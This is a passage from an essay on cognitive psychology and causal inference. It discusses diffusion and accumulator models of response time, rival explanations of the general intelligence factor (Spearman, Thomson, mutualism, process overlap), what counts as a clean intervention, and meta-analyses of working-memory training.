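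Fitting the diffusion model counts against the simplest claim, that older adults are slower only because every step takes them longer by the same factor. It doesn't show that their mental processes are as fast as ever, since they accumulated evidence more slowly in two of the three kinds of task.

### Models that can imitate one another

These conclusions depend on the model being roughly right, and a good fit may be weak evidence of that. The diffusion model's main rival is the *linear ballistic accumulator*, in which each answer has its own total. Each total grows at a constant rate within a trial, without noise, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. Both models let the rate vary from trial to trial. *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) proves that if this variation is allowed to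 take any form, either model can match any pattern of choices and response times.

In the rival model, a total grows at a steady rate to a threshold of 1, so a decision takes 1 divided by the rate. Rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.25 exactly reproduce decision times of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, and other rates would reproduce any other times. The model would therefore fit any set of times if it did not also assume that rates follow a normal distribution, an assumption modellers usually regard as a technical detail.

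Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown (2014), in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models*, replied that nobody had proposed a model with unlimited flexibility in over half a century of work. The models psychologists use can fail to fit data. In 2002 Ratcliff invented several sets of plausible data and showed that the diffusion model could not fit them. This is a good answer to the charge that the models are unfalsifiable, but if a model's fit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the variation, the fit is still only modest evidence that noisy totals and boundaries exist.

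### Changing one quantity at a time

Better evidence comes from experiments that should each change only one of the model's quantities. Harder stimuli should lower the rate at which evidence accumulates, and instructions to be careful should widen the decision boundaries. If each experiment changes only the estimate it should, the estimates probably measure what their names suggest.

Dutilh and colleagues describe such a test, which Andreas Voss and colleagues ran in 2004. People judged whether squares contained more green or more orange pixels, and the researchers varied the difficulty, the need for caution, the proportion of each colour and how easy the response movement was. Each change affected the quantity it was meant to affect, but asking for caution also lengthened the estimated non-decision time. In a 2015 study of recognition memory, Nina Arnold and colleagues found that a similar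 request greatly changed the boundaries but also changed the rate and non-decision time. When they analysed the same kind of data with EZ-diffusion, the unwanted effects disappeared.

Dutilh and colleagues also tested the analysts, by giving 17 teams of experts 14 data sets, each with two conditions, and asking them to infer what differed between the conditions without being told. The teams mostly agreed, and many of the simpler methods did as well as the complex ones, but the choice of method affected the conclusions. Theisen and colleagues describe a systematic disagreement that arose when the experimenters had asked for speed in one condition and accuracy in the other. Teams using the diffusion model often found a change in non-decision time as well as in boundaries, whereas teams using the rival model often found a change in the rate instead.

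This disagreement matters because Jones and Dzhafarov had also asked whether assumptions about what each manipulation affects would make the models less flexible. The only such assumption they found was that asking for speed does not change the rate, and they considered it questionable.

The unwanted effects have two possible explanations. People who try to be careful may really look for longer and press the button more slowly, in which case the estimates are correct and the request is a poor intervention on caution. Or the request may change only caution, and the fitting procedure may wrongly assign part of the effect to another quantity. Such fitting errors can even create correlations between the estimates. Grange and Schuch (2022), in *A spurious correlation between difference scores in evidence-accumulation model parameters*, warn researchers about this problem when they subtract one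 condition's estimates from another's. Miller and Ulrich gave a similar warning about reaction times.

The findings on ageing hold up against some of these doubts. Theisen and colleagues note that the few studies to use the rival model also found higher thresholds and longer non-decision times in older adults, with less clear results for the rate. Since the models make different assumptions about noise, their agreement is stronger evidence than another fit of the same model. But if caution itself lengthens non-decision time, some of the age difference of 1.67 standard deviations in non-decision time may come from older adults' greater caution and not from slower perception and movement. Recordings of electrical activity in the finger muscles could help settle this, because they show when a movement begins without relying on either model.

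## Why scores on different mental tests go together

The diffusion model deals with quick choices in a single task. The question of common causes also arises with intelligence tests, which combine many seemingly unrelated tasks, such as defining words, completing a pattern of shapes, doing mental arithmetic and repeating a string of digits. People who do well on any one of these tasks usually do better than average on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the *positive manifold*, and have found it in many populations and with almost every kind of mental test.

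Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests go together. Among the pupils he studied, even the ability to tell musical notes apart was related to marks in classics, though it was less closely related to the other scores than classics was. He inferred that every test draws on one general ability and on an ability specific to that test. He later thought of the general ability as a kind of mental energy.

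Psychologists use the letter *g* both for this supposed ability and for the *general factor*, the single statistical dimension that best summarises a set of positively correlated scores. They can calculate a general factor, but they disagree about whether it corresponds to anything that causes people to do well.

### Spearman's test

Spearman had a way of checking his inference. Suppose that scores in vocabulary, reasoning, arithmetic and digit span correlate with general ability at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and that nothing else connects them. Any two tests then correlate at the product of their correlations with the common cause, just as speed and consistency did when practice was their only link:

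| | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations of the pairs. Vocabulary with reasoning and arithmetic with digit span gives 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. Vocabulary with arithmetic and reasoning with digit span gives 0.48 × 0.35, which is also 0.168, and so does the one remaining split. The products agree because each of them multiplies the same four numbers, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. In general, if a single common cause is all that connects four tests,

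r<sub>12</sub> × r<sub>34</sub> = r<sub>13</sub> × r<sub>24</sub>,

where r<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. Spearman calculated such products throughout his tables of correlations and took close agreement as a sign of a general factor.

A set of tests can fail this check even if all the correlations are positive. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.6, and every verbal test correlates with every spatial test at 0.3. The product of the two correlations within the pairs is 0.36, while the product of two correlations across the pairs is 0.09. Broad sets of tests tend to fail this way because some tests are more alike than others. Vocabulary, for example, is more closely related to reading comprehension than to mentally rotating shapes. Most researchers now add factors for groups of similar tests and place the general factor above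 them to account for the correlations between the groups.

The equation follows from Spearman's theory, but the theory doesn't follow from the equation. Some other process might produce the same correlations.

### Many small causes instead of one

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had found such a process by 1914, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). In Thomson's model, the mind contains many independent elements, which he called *bonds*. These might be inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. Each test draws on some of the bonds at random, and a person's score is the sum of her strengths in those bonds.

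Suppose there are 1,000 equally important elements, and that the vocabulary test uses 640 of them and the reasoning test 490. About 64% of the 490, or 314, will also be among the 640. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 640 × 490, which comes to 0.56. In general, tests that use shares p and q of the elements have a share pq in common, so they correlate at about

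pq / √(pq) = √(pq).

The exact figure depends on the draw, but with 1,000 elements it is usually within 0.03 of this. If the arithmetic test uses 36% of the elements and digit span 25%, the six correlations are those in the table above, and the products are again 0.168. So Thomson's model passes Spearman's test even though it includes no general ability.

The scores can all correlate with each other even if no element contributes to every test. If ten tests each draw at random on half of the 1,000 elements, every pair will correlate at about 0.5, but on average only one element will be in all ten tests. Any two scores have causes in common, so they are not causally unrelated in the strong sense, even if no single cause affects all of them.

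Raymond Cattell, a pupil of Spearman's, recalled feeling "something near panic" when he learned of Thomson's result. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Cattell need not have worried, because Thomson had only restated Spearman's theory. Thomson thought the laws of chance were enough to produce the pattern. Tredoux replies that the pattern comes from assuming that every element can contribute to every kind of problem, and that this assumption makes each element a small piece of general ability. He also objects that the model does not explain how the mind would select the right share of its elements for a task.

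Tredoux is right that the assumption matters, because the products would no longer agree if verbal tests drew on one pool of elements and spatial tests on another. But the theories still have different causal implications. Strengthening one of Thomson's elements would raise scores only on the tests that use it, while increasing Spearman's general ability would raise scores on all of them. Thomson also denied that his elements had to be separate parts of the mind or brain, so the lack of a mechanism for selecting them makes his model incomplete but doesn't make it the same as Spearman's.

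The correlations alone can't distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's. One can turn Spearman's model into Thomson's by squaring each test's correlation with general ability and treating the result as the share of elements that the test uses. This is an example of *statistical equivalence*, in which two models predict the same data of a given kind, so testing more people or adding more tests would not help. *Measuring mental capacity*, a sequel to the 2009 paper, shows how to fit Thomson's model to test scores and concludes that the two models fit equally well but "offer radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

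Critics of Thomson have therefore turned to other evidence. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, although a narrow test should use few elements. They also noted that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are only modestly correlated, even though the tasks seem to overlap a lot, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. These objections are reasonable, but the first two rely on intuition about which elements a test uses, because Thomson never said what the elements were.

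In *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, McFarland (2012) dropped Thomson's assumption that an element either contributes fully to a test or not at all. He simulated ten tests that depended on either one ability or eight independent ones. Each ability affected each test by a random amount, and he varied how consistently an ability's effects ran in the same direction. When an ability was as likely to lower a test score as to raise it, the average correlation between tests was about zero, even with only one ability. When an ability's effects nearly always ran in the same direction, the average correlation was 0.66 with one ability and 0.72 with eight. A standard procedure for counting factors never detected all eight abilities. When the effects were most consistent, it found a single factor in 90 of 100 simulated data sets.

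### Abilities that help each other grow

In both Spearman's model and Thomson's, scores go together because they share causes. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities also affect one another. For example, a better memory lets a child try out better strategies, which in turn make her memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake in which several species benefit from each other. A biologist might find that lakes with more of one species also had more of the others, but she would not have to conclude that the lakes differed in some general quality. The psychologists call their theory *mutualism*, the biologists' term for such relationships.

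In the model, each ability starts out small and grows towards a limit. The limits are independent of one another, so a child with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning. But each ability also gets some help from the others, which takes it beyond its own limit. When growth stops, the abilities satisfy

x = K + Mx,

where x is the list of a person's abilities, K is the list of their limits, and M is a table of how much each ability adds to each of the others.

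With two abilities that help each other equally, this becomes x<sub>1</sub> = K<sub>1</sub> + mx<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> = K<sub>2</sub> + mx<sub>1</sub>. The solution is

x<sub>1</sub> = (K<sub>1</sub> + mK<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − m²)

x<sub>2</sub> = (K<sub>2</sub> + mK<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − m²),

so each ability ends up depending on both limits. Suppose m is 0.2. Someone with a limit of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning will reach 12.5 on each. Someone with a limit of 12 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning will reach 14.6 on vocabulary and 12.9 on reasoning. Her reasoning is better than the first person's only because her vocabulary is.

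If the limits are independent and vary equally, the two abilities will correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.38 when m is 0.2. With more abilities, much weaker coupling can produce higher correlations. Two abilities coupled at m = 0.05 would correlate at only 0.10, but when van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, all coupled at 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5. Each ability was strengthened by fifteen others, which also strengthened one another. A single-factor model fitted these data well, although the simulation contained no general ability.

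The positive manifold remained even when about a fifth of the couplings were negative, with one ability holding another back. When abilities helped others of the same kind more than they helped those of other kinds, the simulated scores fell into groups with a general factor above them, as real scores do.

In mutualism, as in Thomson's model, two people can get the same high overall score for different reasons. One may have unusually high limits for memory and the other for language. The general factor is also a poor guide to which abilities matter most. In one simulation, the ability most closely related to the general factor was the one that helped the others most, but in another it was the one the others helped most. From the correlations alone, a psychologist could easily mistake the ability that benefited most for the main cause.

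Mutualism is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model in some cases, such as when every ability helps every other equally, but not in all. Suppose four abilities form a circle and each helps only its two neighbours, with a coupling of 0.2. Neighbours will correlate at 0.43 and opposites at 0.24, so Spearman's products will be 0.18 and 0.06, whereas a one-factor model requires them to be equal. Correlations can therefore rule out some versions of mutualism or of the one-factor model, but not either theory as a whole.

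### A bottleneck in many tests

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory*, which is closer to Thomson's model but more specific about what the tests have in common. It distinguishes processes that handle a particular kind of material, such as words or shapes, from *executive* processes, which keep a person focused on the task and protect what she is holding in mind from distraction. A vocabulary test and a test of mental rotation use different specific processes but share some executive ones. The theory doesn't require every test to use any one process.

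Thomson's elements add up, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, executive processes act as a bottleneck. In a simplified version, a person solves a problem only if she stays focused and has the specific skill it needs. If she stays focused on half the problems, she can't solve more than half, however good she is with shapes, and her scores on different tests will all be low for the same reason. The scores of someone who nearly always stays focused depend mainly on her specific skills, which may be unrelated.

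The theory therefore predicts that correlations between tests will be weaker among more able people, which researchers have often found. It also explains why people's worst responses on a task predict their general score better than their best responses, since lapses of attention show up mostly in the worst ones. But these findings are not strong evidence against a single general ability, because a single ability could also be a bottleneck.

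Kovacs and Conway regard the general factor as an index, like socioeconomic status. Researchers calculate a person's status from her income and degrees, so the status doesn't cause them. Kovacs and Conway think a person's general score likewise summarises her abilities and doesn't cause them. They point out that a general factor is a mathematical consequence of positive correlations, so extracting one does not show that it causes anything. Another group simulated data according to process overlap theory, with no process common to all the tests, and a model with a strong general factor fitted the data.

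This argument seems right about what one can infer from the general factor. But an index can still track a real cause. A doctor might combine temperature, pulse and white-cell count into a score of how ill someone is, and for some patients a single infection would explain all three.

### Not needed or not there?

The theories agree about the correlations but disagree about what connects the abilities and what would happen if one of them changed:

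| Theory | Why two scores correlate | What improving one specific ability would do to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's | Both tests draw on one general ability | Nothing |
| Thomson's | The tests happen to use some of the same elements | Raise scores on tests that share the improved elements |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Improve them, at least during development |
| Process overlap | The tests use some of the same executive processes | Nothing |

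Vocabulary and reasoning affect each other if mutualism is true, but not if Spearman's theory is true. The same correlations are compatible with both theories, so we can't tell from them whether the two abilities affect each other. Rejecting general ability also doesn't establish that different abilities are causally unrelated.

The rival theories show that the positive manifold can arise without a single ability, but they don't show that no such ability exists. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may need elements of general ability, Thomson's overlap and mutualism. They had to add a weak common cause to their own mutualism model to explain why tests more closely related to the general factor tend to be more heritable. It reproduced this pattern only when the genetic influences on different limits were slightly correlated. Correlations between 0.01 and 0.09 were enough,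 but the model was supposed to work without any.

Different sets of tests, if they are varied enough, yield practically the same general factor. Thomson's model predicts this just as a single general ability would, so the finding doesn't favor general ability. In his model, the total score on enough tests draws on most of the mind's elements. Suppose there are two sets of ten tests, and each test draws on a random half of the elements. People's total scores on the two sets will correlate at 0.91, exactly as they would if a single ability produced correlations of 0.5 among all twenty tests.

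Brain damage that affects only one ability might seem to count against mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that abilities may depend on each other while they develop but not afterwards, as short-term memory is important for learning many skills but less so for using them. This is plausible, but their equation doesn't imply it. If x<sub>2</sub> = K<sub>2</sub> + mx<sub>1</sub> continued to hold in adults, losing one ability would gradually lower the other, so their reply works only if the coupling fades once people have grown up.

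They suggest that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with the general factor. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size, among others, but none has won general acceptance as the single cause. This lack of agreement gives only limited support to the alternatives to a single cause, because a real cause could be hard to measure.

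### Does the general factor grow stronger with age?

Studying how abilities develop offers a better chance of telling the theories apart. If abilities begin uncorrelated and become correlated because improvement in one improves others, the general factor should be weak in very young children and strengthen as they grow. If a general ability is there from the start, the factor need not strengthen with age.

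Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested mutualism with scores from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He estimated how much of the variation in total scores the general factor accounted for at each age. The estimate rose slightly until about age 10, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many tests the age groups had taken. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he noted important limitations.

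The result counts against some versions of mutualism, those in which correlations build up slowly through childhood. In the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, the general factor strengthened and later weakened when the coupling was 0.05. When it was 0.065, the general factor reached full strength before average ability had risen much, and then stayed level. A study that began at age 2.5 might miss such an early increase entirely. Van der Maas and colleagues cite research in which scores on different tasks were much less correlated in infants of 7 and 12 months than in older children, as mutualism predicts. However, tests for infants are very different from tests for schoolchildren.

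In a newer study, Moritz Breit and colleagues analysed the scores of 4,129 Germans aged two to nearly ninety on the Wechsler tests, the most widely used intelligence tests. Petrova (2026) reports in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* that the general factor weakened until about age eight, strengthened into early adulthood, and weakened again from people's thirties until about sixty. Simple mutualism doesn't predict the early weakening, and the theory of a constant general ability doesn't predict any of these changes. At every age the general factor was also weaker among more able people, as process overlap theory predicts.

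Both studies compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone as they grew up, so they can't show whether a child whose vocabulary is ahead of her reasoning will later catch up in reasoning.

### Does one ability help another to improve?

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of vocabulary and reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested again about a year and a half later. Among people with the same initial reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning. Likewise, those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A model in which each ability helped the other fitted the data much better than one in which a general ability drove all the changes, or one in which reasoning helped vocabulary but not the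 reverse.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about six, seven and eight. They had predicted stronger effects in younger people, and all the estimates were larger. The standardised effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning, for example, was 0.33 in the first year and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.20 in the older group. They also simulated 1,000 data sets in which a general ability caused all the changes. Their method correctly selected the general-ability model in 999 of them, so it is not simply biased towards mutualism. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports effects of 0.13 to 0.28 between the ages of 7 and 13, using a different reasoning test.

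Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, argue that such effects can appear when neither ability helps the other. Suppose two teenagers get the same score on a reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Since vocabulary and reasoning are correlated, she is probably the better reasoner, and her score was lower than her ability would predict. At the next test she will probably do better than the other teenager because of what statisticians call *regression to the mean*, but it will look as though her vocabulary had improved her reasoning.

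Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2017 study. Without the adjustment for initial reasoning, vocabulary predicted almost no change in reasoning. They explain how the two results fit together:

0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022.

Here 0.203 is the apparent benefit of a larger vocabulary among people with the same initial reasoning score, 0.374 is the correlation between the two initial scores, and −0.602 is the tendency of people with high reasoning scores to gain less. People with large vocabularies tended to start with high reasoning scores, so the apparent benefit and the tendency to gain less cancelled out.

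This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that vocabulary has no effect. Mutualism also implies that people who are close to their limit will gain less. Once two abilities have stopped growing, neither will change, even though each helped raise the other. So the unadjusted result could be close to zero even if mutualism were true. Which analysis to trust depends on why high scorers gained less. The adjustment is misleading if they were having a good day when first tested, but necessary if they were near their limit. Testing people twice within a few days could help to separate these explanations, because only luck would change in that time. The 2019 study allowed for inconsistency within each test, but that doesn't remove the effect of a good or bad day, which affects the whole test.

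A similar dispute arose in 2026, after a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) simulated data with the same correlations, because the original data were not available, and fitted five models to them. All five fitted very well, including one with no effects between the two abilities, only stable differences between children and temporary influences on both abilities at once. Models with and without effects between abilities can therefore fit equally well whether the data come from a single test session or follow people over time.

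Larger samples have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models*, Hofman (2024) analysed data from an online maths program in which about 12,000 children practised counting and addition, and about as many practised multiplication and division. Models described the data accurately only if they included effects between the skills. But even with these effects included, children who improved more in one skill also tended to improve more in the other. A general ability could explain this, and so could help from skills the study did not include. Hofman therefore leaves open a mixture of the two theories.

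Some abilities also seem to develop together without affecting each other. In *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills*, Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2022) describe the two skills as "correlated, but not coupled" in a group of young children that included some with developmental delays. Improvements in one skill went along with improvements in the other, as would be expected if they shared a cause.

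All these analyses also use differences between children to draw conclusions about changes within them. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) examined this inference in four studies that tested the same children more than once. In one study, which followed children for two years, starting when they were 6 to 11 years old, the correlations between tests hardly changed. But the children who improved across many tests in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since the difference between two scores is less reliable than either score. Still, if each child had a general ability that grew at its own steady rate and raised all her scores, we would expect the same children to improve across many tests in both years.

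## Changing one property and watching the other

Theories of intelligence that fit the same correlations often disagree about what would happen if someone improved one ability and left the rest alone. The obvious next step is to try it. Experiments like this seem to answer causal questions about performance without a process model, but there is an argument that they can't:

1. A correlation between two properties fits several causal structures.
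2. To choose between these structures, a researcher must change one property without affecting the other by a separate route.
3. She can know that she has done so only if she knows how people produce the performance.
4. So without a process model, nobody can tell whether either property affects the other.

The first claim is true of most correlations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by James Woodward, gives an algebraic example that also shows how a change could help. Here it is adapted to typing, with invented numbers. Suppose that practice, in thousands of hours, affects both speed and consistency, and that speed also affects consistency:

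speed = 5 × practice + U

consistency = practice + 0.4 × speed + V,

where U and V stand for everything else that matters. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

consistency = 3 × practice + W,

where W is 0.4U + V. A rival theory could keep the equation for speed, replace the equation for consistency with this one, and put the remaining link between U and W down to some unmeasured common cause. The two theories fit exactly the same measurements. But if someone raised a typist's speed by 10 words per minute without giving her any more practice, the original theory predicts that her consistency would rise by 4 points, and the rival predicts no change.

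The second claim is a little too strong, because a researcher could use the piano lessons and typing courses discussed earlier to show, without an experiment, that speed affects consistency. But such circumstances are rare, so the argument depends mostly on whether a researcher needs a process model to know what she has changed.

### What counts as changing only one thing

Woodward and another philosopher, Christopher Hitchcock, have spelled out what an intervention on one factor, X, must be like if it is to show whether X affects another factor, Y:

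- The intervention alone determines X and overrides X's usual causes.
- It doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for any that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. If patients recover because a doctor has given them something, a useless drug will seem to work. An experimenter violates the third condition if she looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle by hand to match it. Her settings will predict storms even though the needle doesn't cause them.

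All four conditions are about causes, so a researcher must know some causal facts before she can discover others. But none is about whether X affects Y. Woodward argues that it must be possible to define an intervention without assuming the answer, because people do learn about causes from experiments.

### Properties that nobody can set directly

An experimenter can't set a typist's speed directly, as a doctor sets the dose of a drug, because speed is an outcome of what the typist does. The experimenter can tell her to hurry, pay her to finish early, give her more practice or change her keyboard. Each of these changes her speed by changing something else, which may also affect her consistency.

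The diffusion model shows how changing one property and watching the other can mislead an experimenter. In the model, an instruction to hurry makes people settle for less evidence, which affects accuracy directly rather than through response time. An experimenter who didn't know the model would see accuracy fall whenever people sped up, and would probably conclude that speed reduces accuracy. This is good evidence that she needs to know how people produce the performance.

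Another difficulty is that a measured property can have parts with different effects. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines a kind that protects against heart disease (HDL) with a kind that promotes it (LDL). Even with no confounding or random error, a study that raised people's total cholesterol would have no clear result, because the same rise could help or harm them depending on which kind had increased.

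The time between two keystrokes likewise includes the wait before a finger moves and the finger's travel time. Gentner found that travel speed mattered most among students and starting time among professionals. Shortening the wait might make a typist less consistent, while moving the finger faster might make no difference. The question "Does speed affect consistency?" would then have no single answer. Test scores have the same problem, because someone's reasoning score can rise if she reasons better, remembers the puzzles or guesses more often.

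Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that interventions in psychology are likely to be both *fat-handed* and *soft*. A fat-handed intervention changes several things at once. A soft one influences its target without fully controlling it, as a bonus influences typing speed. According to Eronen, there are no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft.

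Softness alone doesn't seem so serious. Suppose a researcher offers a bonus to half the typists, chosen at random. The bonus raises their average speed by 5 words per minute and narrows the spread of their intervals by 2 milliseconds. If the bonus affects the spread only through speed, and the effect is proportional, then each extra word per minute narrows the spread by 0.4 milliseconds. The typists' habits still influence their speed, but random choice makes those habits alike on average in the two groups. Fat-handedness is a harder problem, because the calculation assumes that the bonus affects the spread only through speed.

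### What researchers can know without a process model

Random assignment satisfies the condition on what causes the intervention, but it can't prevent the bonus from affecting consistency directly, for example by making typists nervous.

A well-chosen control group can help with that. In a drug trial, patients in the control group take a dummy pill, so both groups expect to recover. The researchers must know that expectations can affect recovery, but they don't need to know how, or how the drug works.

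Researchers can also change the same property in several ways. These are invented results for three ways of making typists faster:

| | Rise in speed (words per minute) | Fall in spread (ms) | Fall in spread per extra word per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Lighter keys | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Metronome | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |

If speed were the only route and its effect were proportional, all three numbers in the last column would be the same. They are not, so either the metronome steadies typists in some other way or the other two methods have side effects. But a bonus and lighter keys have little in common, and it would be a coincidence if unrelated side effects gave them the same ratio. Their agreement is therefore evidence that speed itself matters.

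*Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) develops a more formal version of this idea. Researchers change several variables in turn and draw an arrow from one to another if changing the first changes the second. An arrow may represent a chain of effects, so they remove any arrow that a longer path could explain. They also look for variables that predict an outcome by the same rule under every manipulation. The outcome's direct causes should do this unless a manipulation acts on the outcome itself. The paper applies the method to attitudes towards eating meat.

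Using several manipulations could also have protected the experimenter who told people to hurry. If she had also tried a lighter button, she would have found that people can be faster without being less accurate, even if she knew nothing about evidence or boundaries. But she would have had to think of the lighter button, and a model of the process makes such manipulations easier to think of. Several manipulations can also share a side effect, such as making people try harder.

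To show that two correlated features of performance are causally unrelated, an experimenter needs some causal knowledge, mainly about the other effects her manipulations might have, but she doesn't need a model of how people produce the performance.

### Training memory to improve reasoning

Psychologists have run a large experiment of this kind on working memory and reasoning. People who can hold and manipulate more information in mind usually do better on tests of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 86 samples with an average correlation of 0.48. Another meta-analysis estimated a correlation of 0.72 between the underlying abilities rather than the test scores. If a better working memory makes people better at reasoning, training their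 memory should raise their reasoning scores.

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a memory task improved scores on reasoning tests. In the task, called *dual n-back*, people follow two streams of items, one seen and one heard, and respond whenever an item matches the one a certain number of places earlier in its stream. The task became harder as participants improved. After 8 to 19 days of practice, at about 25 minutes a day, they had gained more on the reasoning tests than people who had not trained. But the groups were small, and the comparison groups were given no other task, so the trained participants might simply have tried harder.

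Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 87 publications with 145 comparisons between trained and control groups, all tested before and after training. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory*, combined 52 comparisons, involving 3,737 healthy adults, and 33 of these also measured reasoning. These are the average benefits of training, in standard deviations:

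| | Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | Rodas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks much like the trained ones | about 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | | 0.007 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic together | under 0.1 | |

Training therefore made people much better at the tasks they practised, slightly better at other memory tasks, and hardly any better at reasoning.

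The measured benefit depended on the control group, as the placebo example would suggest. Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017) report in *Working memory training in healthy young adults* that the benefit for adults' nonverbal ability in the 2016 meta-analysis was 0.20 when the control group did nothing and 0.10 when it did some other activity. Among studies with an active control group and at least 20 people per group, the average benefit was 0.01. In four of the five studies with the largest benefits, the control group had inexplicably got worse, by more than the trained group had improved.

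Not everyone accepts this conclusion. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2015), a meta-analysis of n-back training, found some improvement in reasoning, though critics objected to how it selected studies and calculated their effects. Chan, Mueller and Masson (2019), in *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training*, taught memory strategies to children aged 6 to 9, who then did better on a new problem-solving task than children in an active control group. But the study had only 64 children in four groups, and the strategies might have helped with the new problems directly rather than by improving the children's memory.

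### Did the training change working memory?

*Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal* points out that working memory training can fail to improve reasoning for several reasons. Working memory may have little effect on reasoning, but it is also possible that the tests do not measure the right abilities or that the training did not improve working memory.

*What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory* supports the last possibility, suggesting that people may learn strategies that help only with certain tasks. Someone who learns to remember digits as dates will repeat longer strings of digits but won't remember shapes any better. The British Psychological Society's *Working memory training won’t make you more intelligent* describes a study in which about half of 225 German teenagers spent 40 hours over two years practising three memory tasks. They improved on all three but did not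 become more intelligent. Since they practised versions of the tasks used to measure their working memory, they may only have become better at those tasks. Clark and colleagues ran a six-week trial with 76 adults and found no benefit on any of the tests they gave before and after training, including two of working memory. A trial that doesn't change working memory can't show whether changing it would affect reasoning.

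A different manipulation produced a different result. Hagemann and colleagues asked 60 students to solve pattern-completion reasoning puzzles while a metronome ticked once a second. Some had to say a random digit on every beat, which is hard to do without keeping track of earlier digits. They solved fewer puzzles than the others, and this difference accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. Students who repeated "one, two, three, four" or pressed keys in a fixed order did as well as those with no second task, so having a second task was not enough by itself to lower scores. In a second study, similar manipulations accounted for 40% of the variation in scores on working memory tests.

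Occupying people's working memory makes them worse at reasoning, but training it doesn't seem to make them better. Perhaps the training changed working memory too little, or people may need a certain amount of it for these puzzles and gain nothing from having more. Inventing random digits may also interfere with more than working memory, since it requires people to suppress familiar sequences. Choosing between these explanations would require further manipulations or a model of how people solve the puzzles.

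### How much a null result can rule out

An experiment can show that an effect is small, but not that it is exactly zero. In an *equivalence test*, researchers set bounds in advance within which an effect would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside them. Rodas and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.105 to 0.118 for the effect of training on reasoning. This would pass a test with bounds of −0.2 and 0.2, but not one with bounds of −0.1 and 0.1.

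The wider bounds are useless for deciding whether working memory affects reasoning. Training improved working memory by only 0.18 standard deviations, so even if every gain in memory produced an equal gain in reasoning, the improvement in reasoning would fall within the bounds. The wider bounds might be sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for the training.

A fairer test compares the result with what a causal effect would predict:

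| Gain in reasoning for each standard deviation of working memory | Predicted effect of training on reasoning | Inside the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.18 | No |
| 0.72 | 0.13 | No, but only just |
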